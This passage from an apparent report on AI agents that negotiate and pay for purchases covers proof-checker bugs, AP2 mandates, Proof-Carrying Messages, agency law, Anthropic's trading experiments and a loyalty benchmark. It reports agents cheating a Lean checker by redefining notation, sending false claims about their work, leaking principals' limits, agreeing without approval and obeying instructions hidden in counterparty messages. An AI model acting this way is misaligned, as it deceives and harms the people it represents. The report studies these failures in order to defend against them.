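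Six days later, Lean's developers fixed an error that did affect the recommended method (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. According to the Lean developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, each checker had a different error. Lean never examined one expression in the proof, and the old version of nanoda examined it but wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their error, so the latest version was not vulnerable.

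Independent checkers still made the attack harder, because it needed two errors instead of one. But the chance of both failing can be higher than the product of their separate probabilities, because an attacker can search for errors that work together, and AI makes that search easier. Some checkers also share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean probably has some of the same errors as Lean's official checker, from which it is derived. The July error affected both. More independent options now exist, and by November 2026 Lean Kernel Arena was testing more than a dozen checkers.

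Other failures lie outside the checker's logic. Lean's developers fixed a memory fault that an attacker could have exploited to prove a false statement on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean's text handling that made it display a nonsensical proof as correct. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have cheated a Lean submission system by redefining the notation so that the statement they had to prove became trivial. The Airlock therefore has to construct the statement from the contract's own definitions instead of accepting the agent's version.

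Updating the checkers is difficult during a long contract, because the parties verify a particular copy of the Airlock before they sign and an update changes that copy. The Lean developers announced both soundness errors in the eight days after 20 July 2026. If the family had signed its 30-day contract on that date, the parties would have had to agree on and verify a new version, or continue with a checker that they knew an attacker could fool.

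## Signed authorisations, tamper-evident records and legal responsibility

A correct proof can show that an action fits a contract, but not that the person whose money is being spent agreed to that contract. To hold a buyer to the $55 price, a seller needs evidence that the buyer consented, in a form that nobody can change without detection. The seller also needs the law to treat the software's acceptance as the buyer's own.

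### Signing a $70 limit

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to Google's *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away.

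AP2 records the user's consent in signed digital documents called mandates. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase within them. Checkout mandates cover the goods and payment mandates cover the money. Each kind has an open and a closed version, so a purchase made in the user's absence involves four documents.

Suppose a marketplace lists the bicycle and acts as the merchant. Under the procedure in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the sale would go as follows:

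1. The buyer's agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate identifies the bicycle and the marketplace. The payment mandate caps the price at 7,000 cents, names the payee and includes a hash of the checkout mandate, which ties the two together. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, shows these limits to the buyer, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The software behind the screen signs both mandates, and the buyer can leave.
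3. The agent agrees on $55. The marketplace signs a checkout that lists the bicycle and the price.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates, which contain a hash of the signed checkout, the payee and the amount of 5,500 cents. It signs them with its own key.
5. A credential provider, such as the buyer's digital wallet, checks the signatures, the payee and the amount. If they fit the open payment mandate, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
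6. The marketplace checks that the hash matches its latest checkout and that the buyer's list includes this bicycle.
7. The marketplace's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The processor and the marketplace each return a signed receipt.

If the agent had agreed to pay $75, the credential provider would have compared 7,500 cents with the limit of 7,000 and refused. If someone had substituted a different bicycle, the hash would not have matched. The marketplace doesn't need to see the $70 limit, because it checks the checkout mandates and others check the payment mandates. A marketplace that processes its own payments would see the limit, but only after agreeing on the price.

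AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out every check. If a buyer had authorised up to $70, a seller who tricked the buyer's agent could get it to pay $70 for a bicycle worth $40, but the checks would block any higher price.

The $70 limit applies to a single payment, though. An agent that signed closed mandates for two bicycles at $55 each would stay below the limit both times and spend $110. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Payment companies are allowed to reject a second attempt but don't have to, so the buyer partly relies on the software that controls the agent's key to follow this rule.

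The payment cap can also be misread, because it has to be in cents but one example in the documentation gives it as 100.50. A programmer who copied that format might write 70.00, which another company's software could read as 70 cents.

Some limits are hard to express in AP2, which has standard formats for prices, payees, items and dates, but none for a condition such as "the brakes must work". Someone could define a format for that condition and a procedure for checking it. A merchant whose software did not recognise the condition would have to treat it as unmet, and could then ask the buyer to approve the purchase personally.

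It also matters whose key signed the open mandates. In one arrangement, the buyer has a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank and signs with their own key. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs after getting the buyer's approval on its own screen. The seller then has to trust the company's word that the buyer agreed, and trust it to keep the agent away from the signing key.

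Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see information about what the consumer had authorised.

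### A record that nobody can quietly change

In a dispute, someone can match AP2's mandates and receipts by their hashes to reconstruct what each party approved. But AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep these documents or how to retrieve them. A shared log could preserve them if its operator can't alter old entries unnoticed.

Suppose a log holds eight records, and the third is the acceptance at $55. The log's software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing, reducing eight hashes to four, then two, then one, called the root. The operator signs the root and gives it to the parties. If anyone later changes $55 to $65, the third record's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root.

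To prove that the log contains the acceptance, the operator sends the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The buyer's agent hashes the record, combines that hash with the other three in order, and checks whether the result matches the signed root. This is called an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to it, so a log of a million records needs 20 hashes.

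Such a log is tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, because the operator can still rewrite the records and sign a new root. Nobody will notice unless someone has kept the old root. The operator could also show the buyer one version and the seller another. Independent witnesses can catch this by signing each new root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen.

### Messages that carry evidence

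A log can prove that an agent wrote "my principal approved this sale", but not that the principal approved it. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes a way to check such claims. PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages, a name taken from proof-carrying code, which also inspired Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts. In PCM, a proof is a signed record of an event rather than a mathematical argument.

The central idea is that somebody other than the agent must write the record. A separate service, called the attesting signer, holds the keys and keeps the log. When an agent sends a message, it attaches the relevant records and their inclusion proofs. The recipient's software then gives each claim one of three results:

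- proven, if a record that the agent did not write establishes exactly what the agent claims;
- unproven, if the agent offers no evidence or only its own report, or if the software cannot tell whether the evidence matches;
- failed, if the claim is malformed, the evidence is invalid, or no record supports the claim.

The recipient must reject a message that contains a failed claim, and should treat an unproven claim as merely the sender's word.

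A real approval can still mislead, because an agent chooses the names of its own actions. It could label a request to read a file "bicycle-sale-approved", get its principal to approve the request, and then show the approval to a buyer. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the action the agent proposed, the question put to the person, and the person's answer. The recipient can also demand proof that the approval covers the current request. Without that proof, an agent could use a seller's approval of a $55 sale to justify a sale at $45.

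PCM also lets agents pass authority to one another, which AP2 leaves out of its current version. Suppose the buyer approves a grant allowing the shopping agent to spend up to $70 on this bicycle before 6 p.m. and to delegate the task. The shopping agent can pass the job to a specialised bargaining agent with a limit of $60. The bargaining agent cannot raise its limit to $65 or extend the deadline. The chain of grants must start from a named person's approval of the exact terms, and each later grant may only narrow the one before it. The recipient checks the whole chain, so it rejects a grant that is too wide even if the signer approved it by mistake.

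Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real program runs and human approvals. Of these messages, 712 were lies. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Agent2Agent, Google's general protocol for messages between agents, has no way to check such claims, so a recipient that relied on it would have accepted all 712.

A model of AP2's checks accepted 504 lies, but most of these concerned software tests, websites and files, which AP2 was never meant to verify. It was much better at catching false claims of authority, accepting 21 of 90, though PCM accepted none.

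All 10 lies that PCM accepted relied on outdated evidence. For example, a program had passed its tests and then failed them after someone changed the code, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the bicycle sale, a seller's agent could cite a true record that the courier collected the bicycle on Monday and leave out that the courier returned it on Tuesday. A recipient can refuse old evidence. Ghosh also plans a version in which the sender must include every record since the event it cites.

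PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set beforehand. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, but PCM proved 76 of 78 (97%). For the other two claims, an agent had reached a website that returned a "page not found" error, and PCM wrongly treated the visit as a failure. PCM met the remaining two targets. It never marked an agent's own report as proven, and two separately written checkers agreed on every message.

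PCM accepted few lies partly because Ghosh had fixed faults exposed by an earlier run of the test. In that first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including six that relied on approval of a smaller or different request. Ghosh then reran the test with additional messages. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so other researchers' lies might succeed more often.

Several gaps remain. Nobody can revoke a grant, so a buyer who finds a better bicycle at noon cannot cancel authority that runs until six. This is why the first grant in a chain lasts at most 24 hours. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log entries. A dishonest seller who ran the signer could do the same, so the buyer needs a signer that both sides trust, such as one run by the marketplace. PCM also has no claim type for delivery or payment, because its four types cover only software tests, approvals,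 connections to websites and written files.

A log can't show events that nobody recorded. If the two agents settle a side deal over another channel, the log will still look complete and consistent. In PCM, the sender also chooses which records to disclose, so it can prove that something happened but not that nothing else did. Nor do valid signatures and proofs show that a bargain was good, since those for a sale at $68 would be just as valid as those for a sale at $55.

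### Whose contract it is

Signatures and logs provide evidence, but the law determines whom the agreement binds. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model text that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the programs' actions. The bicycle sale can therefore be binding even though neither principal has read the terms. The Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct.

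Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A seller could use the buyer's signed AP2 mandate as such evidence.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, similarly provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. The Model Law is a template for legislation, so it has legal force only in countries that enact it.

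An AI agent is not an agent under traditional agency law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, requires an agent to be a person and calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way its user could not have foreseen, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had failed.

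A Canadian tribunal reached a comparable result in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned information given carelessly, not a contract negotiated by the chatbot, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

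### When an agent exceeds its limit

Suppose the buyer sends a friend to buy the bicycle for at most $70, and the friend agrees to $75. Under agency law, the friend had no actual authority to pay that much. The buyer may still have to pay if the friend had apparent authority, meaning that the buyer's words or actions led the seller to reasonably believe that the friend could agree to the price. The buyer can also ratify the deal afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping the bicycle on those terms. Otherwise, the buyer owes nothing, and the friend may have to compensate the seller for claiming authority that the friend did not have.

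If the buyer's agent is an AI, a court could treat the agreement as the buyer's own act, carried out with a tool, or apply the rules of apparent authority by analogy. The buyer would probably have to honour the $75 price either way, because the seller had no reason to know about a private limit. The difference matters more when an agent does something its user never set it up to do, such as selling the user's old bicycle to pay for the new one. A court applying apparent authority would ask what the user had done to make it reasonable for the other party to believe the agent was authorised, while a court that treated the agent as a tool might hold the user responsible anyway.

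The buyer could avoid the problem by showing the seller the limit. A seller who has seen a signed limit of $70 can hardly claim to have believed the agent could pay $75. But this would weaken the buyer's bargaining position.

AP2 would stop the $75 payment, but the agent's message accepting the price might already have formed a contract, leaving the buyer in breach for not paying. A marketplace could prevent this by stating in its terms that no sale exists until the credential provider and the merchant have accepted the mandates. Without such a term, a court would have to decide whether the message or the completed checkout was the acceptance.

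### When an agent makes a mistake

A mistake can be so large that the other side must notice it. Suppose the buyer's agent confuses cents with dollars and offers $5,500 for the bicycle. Under the Model Law, the seller could not rely on the offer if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. An offer of $75 would not alert the seller to a mistake, so this rule would not help the buyer.

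The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a narrower rule for people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. If someone buying a bicycle types $550 instead of $55 and the seller's agent offers no way to prevent or correct the error, the buyer can cancel, provided they promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the bicycle, and have not benefited from it. Someone whose own agent made the mistake is not covered by this rule and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, where the outcome often depends on whether the other side knew or had reason to know of the error.

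When both sides of a trade are programs, it is harder to say what the other side knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known, found that the programmer had not set out to exploit such a mistake, and held that Quoine had no right to cancel.

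That reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same input in the same way. The programmer had chosen the price rule, so it made sense to ask what the programmer was thinking. Nobody writes such a rule for an agent built on a language model, and its user may never see the offer. A court could consider what the user or the developer knew, or what a reasonable person would have noticed in the messages. It might also have to decide whether a seller who used prompt injection to cause the mistake had committed fraud.

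A human agent who ignores instructions may have to compensate a principal who must honour the resulting deal, but software has no money of its own. The buyer in the $75 sale would have to seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent. The result would depend on that company's terms of service, consumer protection law, and whether a court considered the agent defective for agreeing to a price $5 above its limit.

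## Whether people can tell a good deal from a bad one

A principal who wants compensation for a bad deal first has to notice that it was bad. The simplest check is to look at the outcome. If an agent buys the bicycle for $65, the buyer can see that the deal is worth $5 to them, because their limit was $70. But they can't see from the price that the seller would have taken $40, so they can't tell that $25 of the $30 surplus went to the seller.

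### One bicycle at two prices

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office for Project Deal and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee's answers went into their agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

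The researchers ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. People later exchanged the goods traded in only one market, an all-Opus one, and they learned which one it was only after answering a survey about all four. Agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

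The choice of model affected prices. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price effects may be somewhat overstated because the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder.

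The participants' ratings hardly reflected any of this. They scored the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. These averages don't prove that people thought every deal was fair, because ratings of deals that favoured opposite sides could cancel out. Satisfaction with individual deals was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

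Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and ranked the sets of items they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to the rankings, a split at least this uneven would still occur 34.5% of the time. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but the sample is too small to show it. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency to notice.

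The participants also had little reason to look closely. Each averaged between five and six deals per market, so a difference of $2.50 per deal comes to about $14. They were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one asked to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler". They received different items in the four markets, and someone who wanted the snowboard could reasonably prefer the market in which they got it, even at a worse price. A person selling a car would probably examine the price more carefully, but would still not know what the buyer had been willing to pay.

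People can also misjudge why they did well. Sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect.

### What the agents did not know about their principals

One participant's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned, which for most people wouldn't be a sensible purchase at any price. The agent had correctly guessed his taste from a short interview, but nobody had told it that he already had that snowboard.

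Anthropic measured this kind of ignorance in Project Swap, a more controlled sequel published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare their ranking with their agent's.

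The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation. An agent choosing between two books would still pick the one its principal liked less about 39% of the time.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about the people they represented. A more capable negotiator cannot fully make up for that missing information, although the choice of model mattered more than the instructions when the researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times.

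凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Financial Times report, adds that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals ranked lower, so that everyone would get a book. Someone who received a dull book could not tell from it whether the agent had misjudged their taste or conceded on purpose. A longer interview would help prevent misjudgments, but deliberate concessions call for a mandate that sets how much the agent may concede for other people's benefit.

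### Completed deals that breach an agent's duties

An agent can also reach an acceptable price in a way that its principal would object to. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested for this using duties that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* gives to human agents. Liu uses these duties as a standard of conduct and does not argue that software already owes them.

The benchmark combines 252 situations with seven tactics the counterparty might use, which gives 1,764 scenarios. The situations include refunds, hospital bills, rent deposits and sales between individuals. In each, a simulated principal sets one threshold for terms the agent may accept on its own and a lower limit it must never go below. For the bicycle, the seller might let the agent accept $55 or more, require it to ask about anything from $40 to $55, and rule out anything less. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens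 the limit during the negotiation. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

To count as a faithful success, an agent must reach a deal within its mandate if one is possible, and otherwise make none. It must also meet three duties throughout:

- loyalty, which means never accepting terms worse than the principal's current limit;
- obedience, which means getting approval wherever the mandate requires it;
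- confidentiality, which means not revealing the limit, private facts, or weaknesses such as a deadline.

Liu measured candour and diligence separately.

The counterparty follows a fixed script, so every agent faces the same opponent. It concedes a set fraction of the remaining gap after each refusal and improves its best offer if the agent supplies relevant evidence. If the agent reveals its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that and makes no further concessions.

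Liu tested 17 models with publicly available weights on 1,435 of the scenarios, and their rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple program that followed careful rules reached 92%, so the scenarios could be solved, although the program's author knew how the benchmark worked. The table shows how often the models committed various breaches and whether a principal could detect each one from the final terms.

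| Breach | Rate across the 17 models | Detectable from the final terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms worse than the limit | 1–26% | Yes |
| Agreeing, or sharing a document, without required approval | 2–23% | Sometimes, by someone who remembers what they approved |
| Revealing private facts | 3–33% | No |
| Revealing the limit | 2–80% | No |
| Obeying an instruction hidden in the counterparty's message | 5–57% of the negotiations that contained one | Rarely |

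All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one scenario, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, running on Google's Gemma 4 26B, asked for $165 but said it would file a complaint if it got less than $145. The provider settled at $145, exactly the customer's limit. A customer who saw only the result would find that the agent had done as instructed.

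Liu measured the effect of such a sentence by replaying the same scenarios with and without it. On a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could reach, the careful program averaged 0.70. When it also stated its limit, its average fell to zero. If the bicycle's seller could get at most $70, those scores would correspond to sale prices of $61 and $40.

Liu also added such a sentence to the first message of agents running on two of the language models. The score fell by 0.30 to 0.32, or about $9 on the bicycle, in negotiations where both versions ended in agreement and the agent had not revealed its limit unprompted. This is a worst case, because current AI counterparties often don't exploit a limit they have learned.

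Across all the models, 48% of the 13,755 completed agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The share was 18% for the most faithful model and 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest in its family. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the principal still got terms better than their limit, so even a person who compared the price with the limit would have seen nothing wrong.

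Completing a deal is a weak test of an agent's faithfulness because an agent can always get a deal by giving enough away. Liu included a program that accepted the first offer it received. It made a deal every time, and 99% of those deals were worse than the principal's limit. The language models that made more deals also tended to be more faithful, so the rate of completed deals is a reasonable guide to which of these models to choose, but a much weaker guide to whether a particular deal was faithful.

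The percentages may not apply to the agents that people now use. The largest model had 120 billion parameters, Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, and the study included none of the leading commercial models. The scenarios were artificial, and the counterparty was unusually ruthless. The study may also have undercounted leaks, because its detection software searched for specific facts and figures and would have missed an agent that hinted at its limit in other words.

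Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a program that blocks forbidden deals. The program removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but it did not reduce leaks because it did not read the messages. A prompt from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but it also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

### Approving each move or handing over the negotiation

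If people can't judge a deal from its outcome, they might do better by supervising the bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of using the same AI system in the trading game with coloured chips. An adviser recommended each move, and the person could change it. A coach commented on a move the person had already planned. A delegate made the move for the person, who could read its reasons but not stop it.

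The researchers put 243 people into groups of three. Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, in varying order. At every turn, players could use the AI, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, or act alone. Each player received $10 plus a bonus based on their gains, which averaged $4.50. The table compares the help players said they would choose for another game with how well the groups did. The last row uses results from 72 people who played without AI in an earlier experiment.

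| Help available | Share of players who preferred it | Group's share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62.1% |
| None | 21% | 53.7% |

The preference for the adviser over the delegate is very unlikely to be due to chance. The delegate may well have served people better in this game, but the evidence for that is weaker and doesn't settle the question. Its advantage over playing without AI had a *p*-value of 0.03, which rose to 0.10 after a correction for making three such comparisons, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also compared each kind of help with the earlier experiment and did not test the delegate directly against the adviser.

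An adviser may add so little because people change some of the offers it recommends. The delegate proposed larger and less even exchanges, which gave the other players more and created more value overall. People with an adviser sent its recommended offer unchanged only 71% of the time, and people with a coach kept their own first offer 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues argue that this editing removed many of the valuable but complicated offers. If so, players made their results worse by judging individual offers themselves, even though they could see the AI's reasons.

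Delegates may even have helped players who did not use them. In games where a delegate was available, players who made all their own proposals each got 21.8% of the best possible group gain, compared with 17.9% for players in the earlier experiment, though this difference was also not significant after correction. They probably benefited from the better offers that other players' delegates made. These players might therefore have credited their own judgement for a gain that came partly from someone else's agent.

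Players' wish to keep control was understandable. The researchers deliberately did not tell them that the AI bargained better than people, and each player had only one short game in which to find out. One said of the adviser, "I also like that I still have full control." The game also left out many of the dangers in Liu's scenarios. Players could not send free-form messages, so a delegate could not give away a passport number or obey a hidden instruction. A person approving messages in a real negotiation might be poor at judging a price of $62 but quick to stop an agent from revealing a home address.

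Developers have not settled how often an agent should ask. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is weighing this and how suspicious an agent should be of its counterparty. The company has reportedly sought advice from law firms on how lawyers serve their clients while reaching fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment.

### What a reviewer needs besides the price

A reviewer judging the $65 bicycle deal would first need to know the buyer's alternatives. The price is reasonable if similar bicycles cost $80, and poor if another seller was offering one for $50. The seller's alternatives matter too. In Project Deal, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid against each other, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Someone who saw only Haiku's sale would not know that other buyers might have paid more.

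The reviewer would also need the principal's instructions as they stood when the agent accepted the deal. In Liu's benchmark, 13% of the agreements reached after the principal tightened a limit met only the old limit. Such a deal would look correct to a reviewer who had only the earlier instructions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This would help with limits and permissions, but it could not record preferences the principal never thought to mention, such as not wanting a second snowboard.

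Leaks and hidden instructions appear only in the transcript. Negotiators who gain equally may also behave differently, as Qian and Zhu (2026) warn after comparing people with language models in the chip-trading game. A reviewer can tell whether the agent asked its principal before accepting only if the transcript includes their private exchanges as well as the messages to the counterparty. Software can search the transcript for the principal's limit or an address, and signed logs can protect it from later changes.

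Even with all three, the reviewer might not know whether another agent would have done better, because one sale can't show that. Suppose the prices of similar bicycles vary with a standard deviation of $10, and one agent pays $2.50 more than another on average. A reviewer would need about 250 purchases by each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. A person who buys one bicycle couldn't collect that much data, though a marketplace could.

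Comparing agents on the same items takes far fewer sales. Anthropic needed only 44 items to find that Opus got $3.64 more than Haiku, because each item had sold once through each model. Outside an experiment, a bicycle sells only once, so a reviewer would have to replay the negotiation in simulation with several different agents. The result would then depend on how closely the simulated counterparty's bargaining matched the real one's.

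## Whether people can read the terms and the proofs

A principal who can't judge a finished deal might do better to read its terms before the agent starts. How much there is to read depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What a person has to read | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | The source code, or a statement of what the program does | Check a proof that the code fits the statement |
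| Remote attestation | The source code, and which companies' hardware and keys the report relies on | Check the signature and compare the hashes |
| Smart contract | The code or its specification, and who reports on delivery | Carry out the steps |
| Contract that requires proofs | The clauses, the goal, the tool models and the expert's prompt | Check each proof |
| Signed mandate | The limits on the approval screen | Check signatures, hashes and amounts |

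A person who trusts the checker can ignore the proofs, but the principal or someone the principal trusts still has to read the terms. For the travel contract, Ciliberto and colleagues expect the parties to do this at signing, when they review the evidence that the tool models are accurate and agree that the clauses and the chosen expert express the protection they want.

### The specification gap

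A proof shows that an action meets the written terms, but not that the terms match what the parties meant. This mismatch between terms and intent is the specification gap. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparing the set of outcomes the specification allows with the set the user wants to allow. The specification is too loose if it allows an outcome the user does not want to allow, and too strict if it excludes one the user does. Software can often compare two specifications with each other, but it cannot compare a specification with what the user wants to allow, because only the user knows that. The gap can be expensive, as it was for Terra's users, who lost their money even though its code worked as written.

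Suppose the family in the travel contract wants to spend no more than 2,000 euros in total, but the first draft of the budget clause limits "the sum of the room prices" to that amount. The agent books rooms at three hotels for 650 euros each and correctly proves that the sum, 1,950 euros, is within the limit. Each hotel then adds a 40-euro cleaning fee, so the family pays 2,070 euros.

A second draft counts all charges, including fees, and subtracts refunds. This time the three rooms cost 650 euros each with fees included. The agent cancels one, and when the hotel promises to return the 650 euros, the recorded total falls to 1,300. The agent books a replacement for 690 euros, which brings the total to 1,990. If the hotel keeps 100 euros as a cancellation charge, the family has spent 2,090.

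A third draft never subtracts refunds. The total stays at 1,950 after the cancellation, so the agent can spend only 50 euros on a replacement, even if the hotel has returned all the money. This draft is too strict, while the first two are too loose. Subtracting a refund only when the money arrives would solve both problems, but a reader has to think about late or partial refunds to see why that wording is better.

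### How well people read formal terms

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can find such problems. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true over time. In a simplified form of it, "F[0,5] delivered" means that at some moment in the next five days, the bicycle is at the buyer's door. A courier who delivers the bicycle on Tuesday and takes it away on Wednesday satisfies this formula. The reader therefore has to consider everything the formula allows, not just what usually happens.

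The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. In each case, the 62 participants saw a starting position and a specification that the blue team's plan had to meet. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. After instruction and practice, each person judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

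Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for choosing among the three answers at random. However, half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants leaned towards approval. They accepted valid specifications more often than not, but they did the same with specifications that allowed a loss. In a contract, that mistake would mean signing terms with a loophole.

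Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants with greater familiarity scored somewhat higher, but these 13 were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it.

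Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret such specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on people. Trained readers do better at simpler tasks. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues summarise, students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in one formal language, but only 63% of its incomplete operations.

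The experiment used a game on a grid rather than a contract, and most of the participants had only just learned the notation. People can understand a price cap of $70 without temporal logic, so the results are more relevant to clauses about order, deadlines and exceptions, such as the refund rule. The specifications in the experiment contained at most 49 symbols, and a full contract would be much longer.

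### When AI writes the terms

Few principals would write formal terms themselves. Most would probably describe what they want and have an AI model translate it. Some of the resulting mistakes do little harm because software catches them before anyone relies on the terms. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 models with public weights wrote specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of the specifications passed an automatic check. With the other three, none passed, because of errors such as missing modules.

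A well-formed specification with the wrong meaning is more dangerous than a malformed one. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors in a set of failed translations. The model left out part of the requirement 32 times, and in 23 cases the formula could be true even though someone had broken the rule.

Models can mistranslate small words too. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one mistake, it treated "unless" as a simple negation when the engineers had meant "until a condition occurs". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But Dai and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5 wrote contracts for short Python programs, a familiar task for such models. Of its contracts that raised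 no false alarms, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version of the program.

People who are asked whether AI-written terms look right may miss these errors. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) had participants rate specifications that language models had written from food-safety law. It warns that participants may not have fully considered the specifications' practical consequences.

### Templates, plain language and test cases

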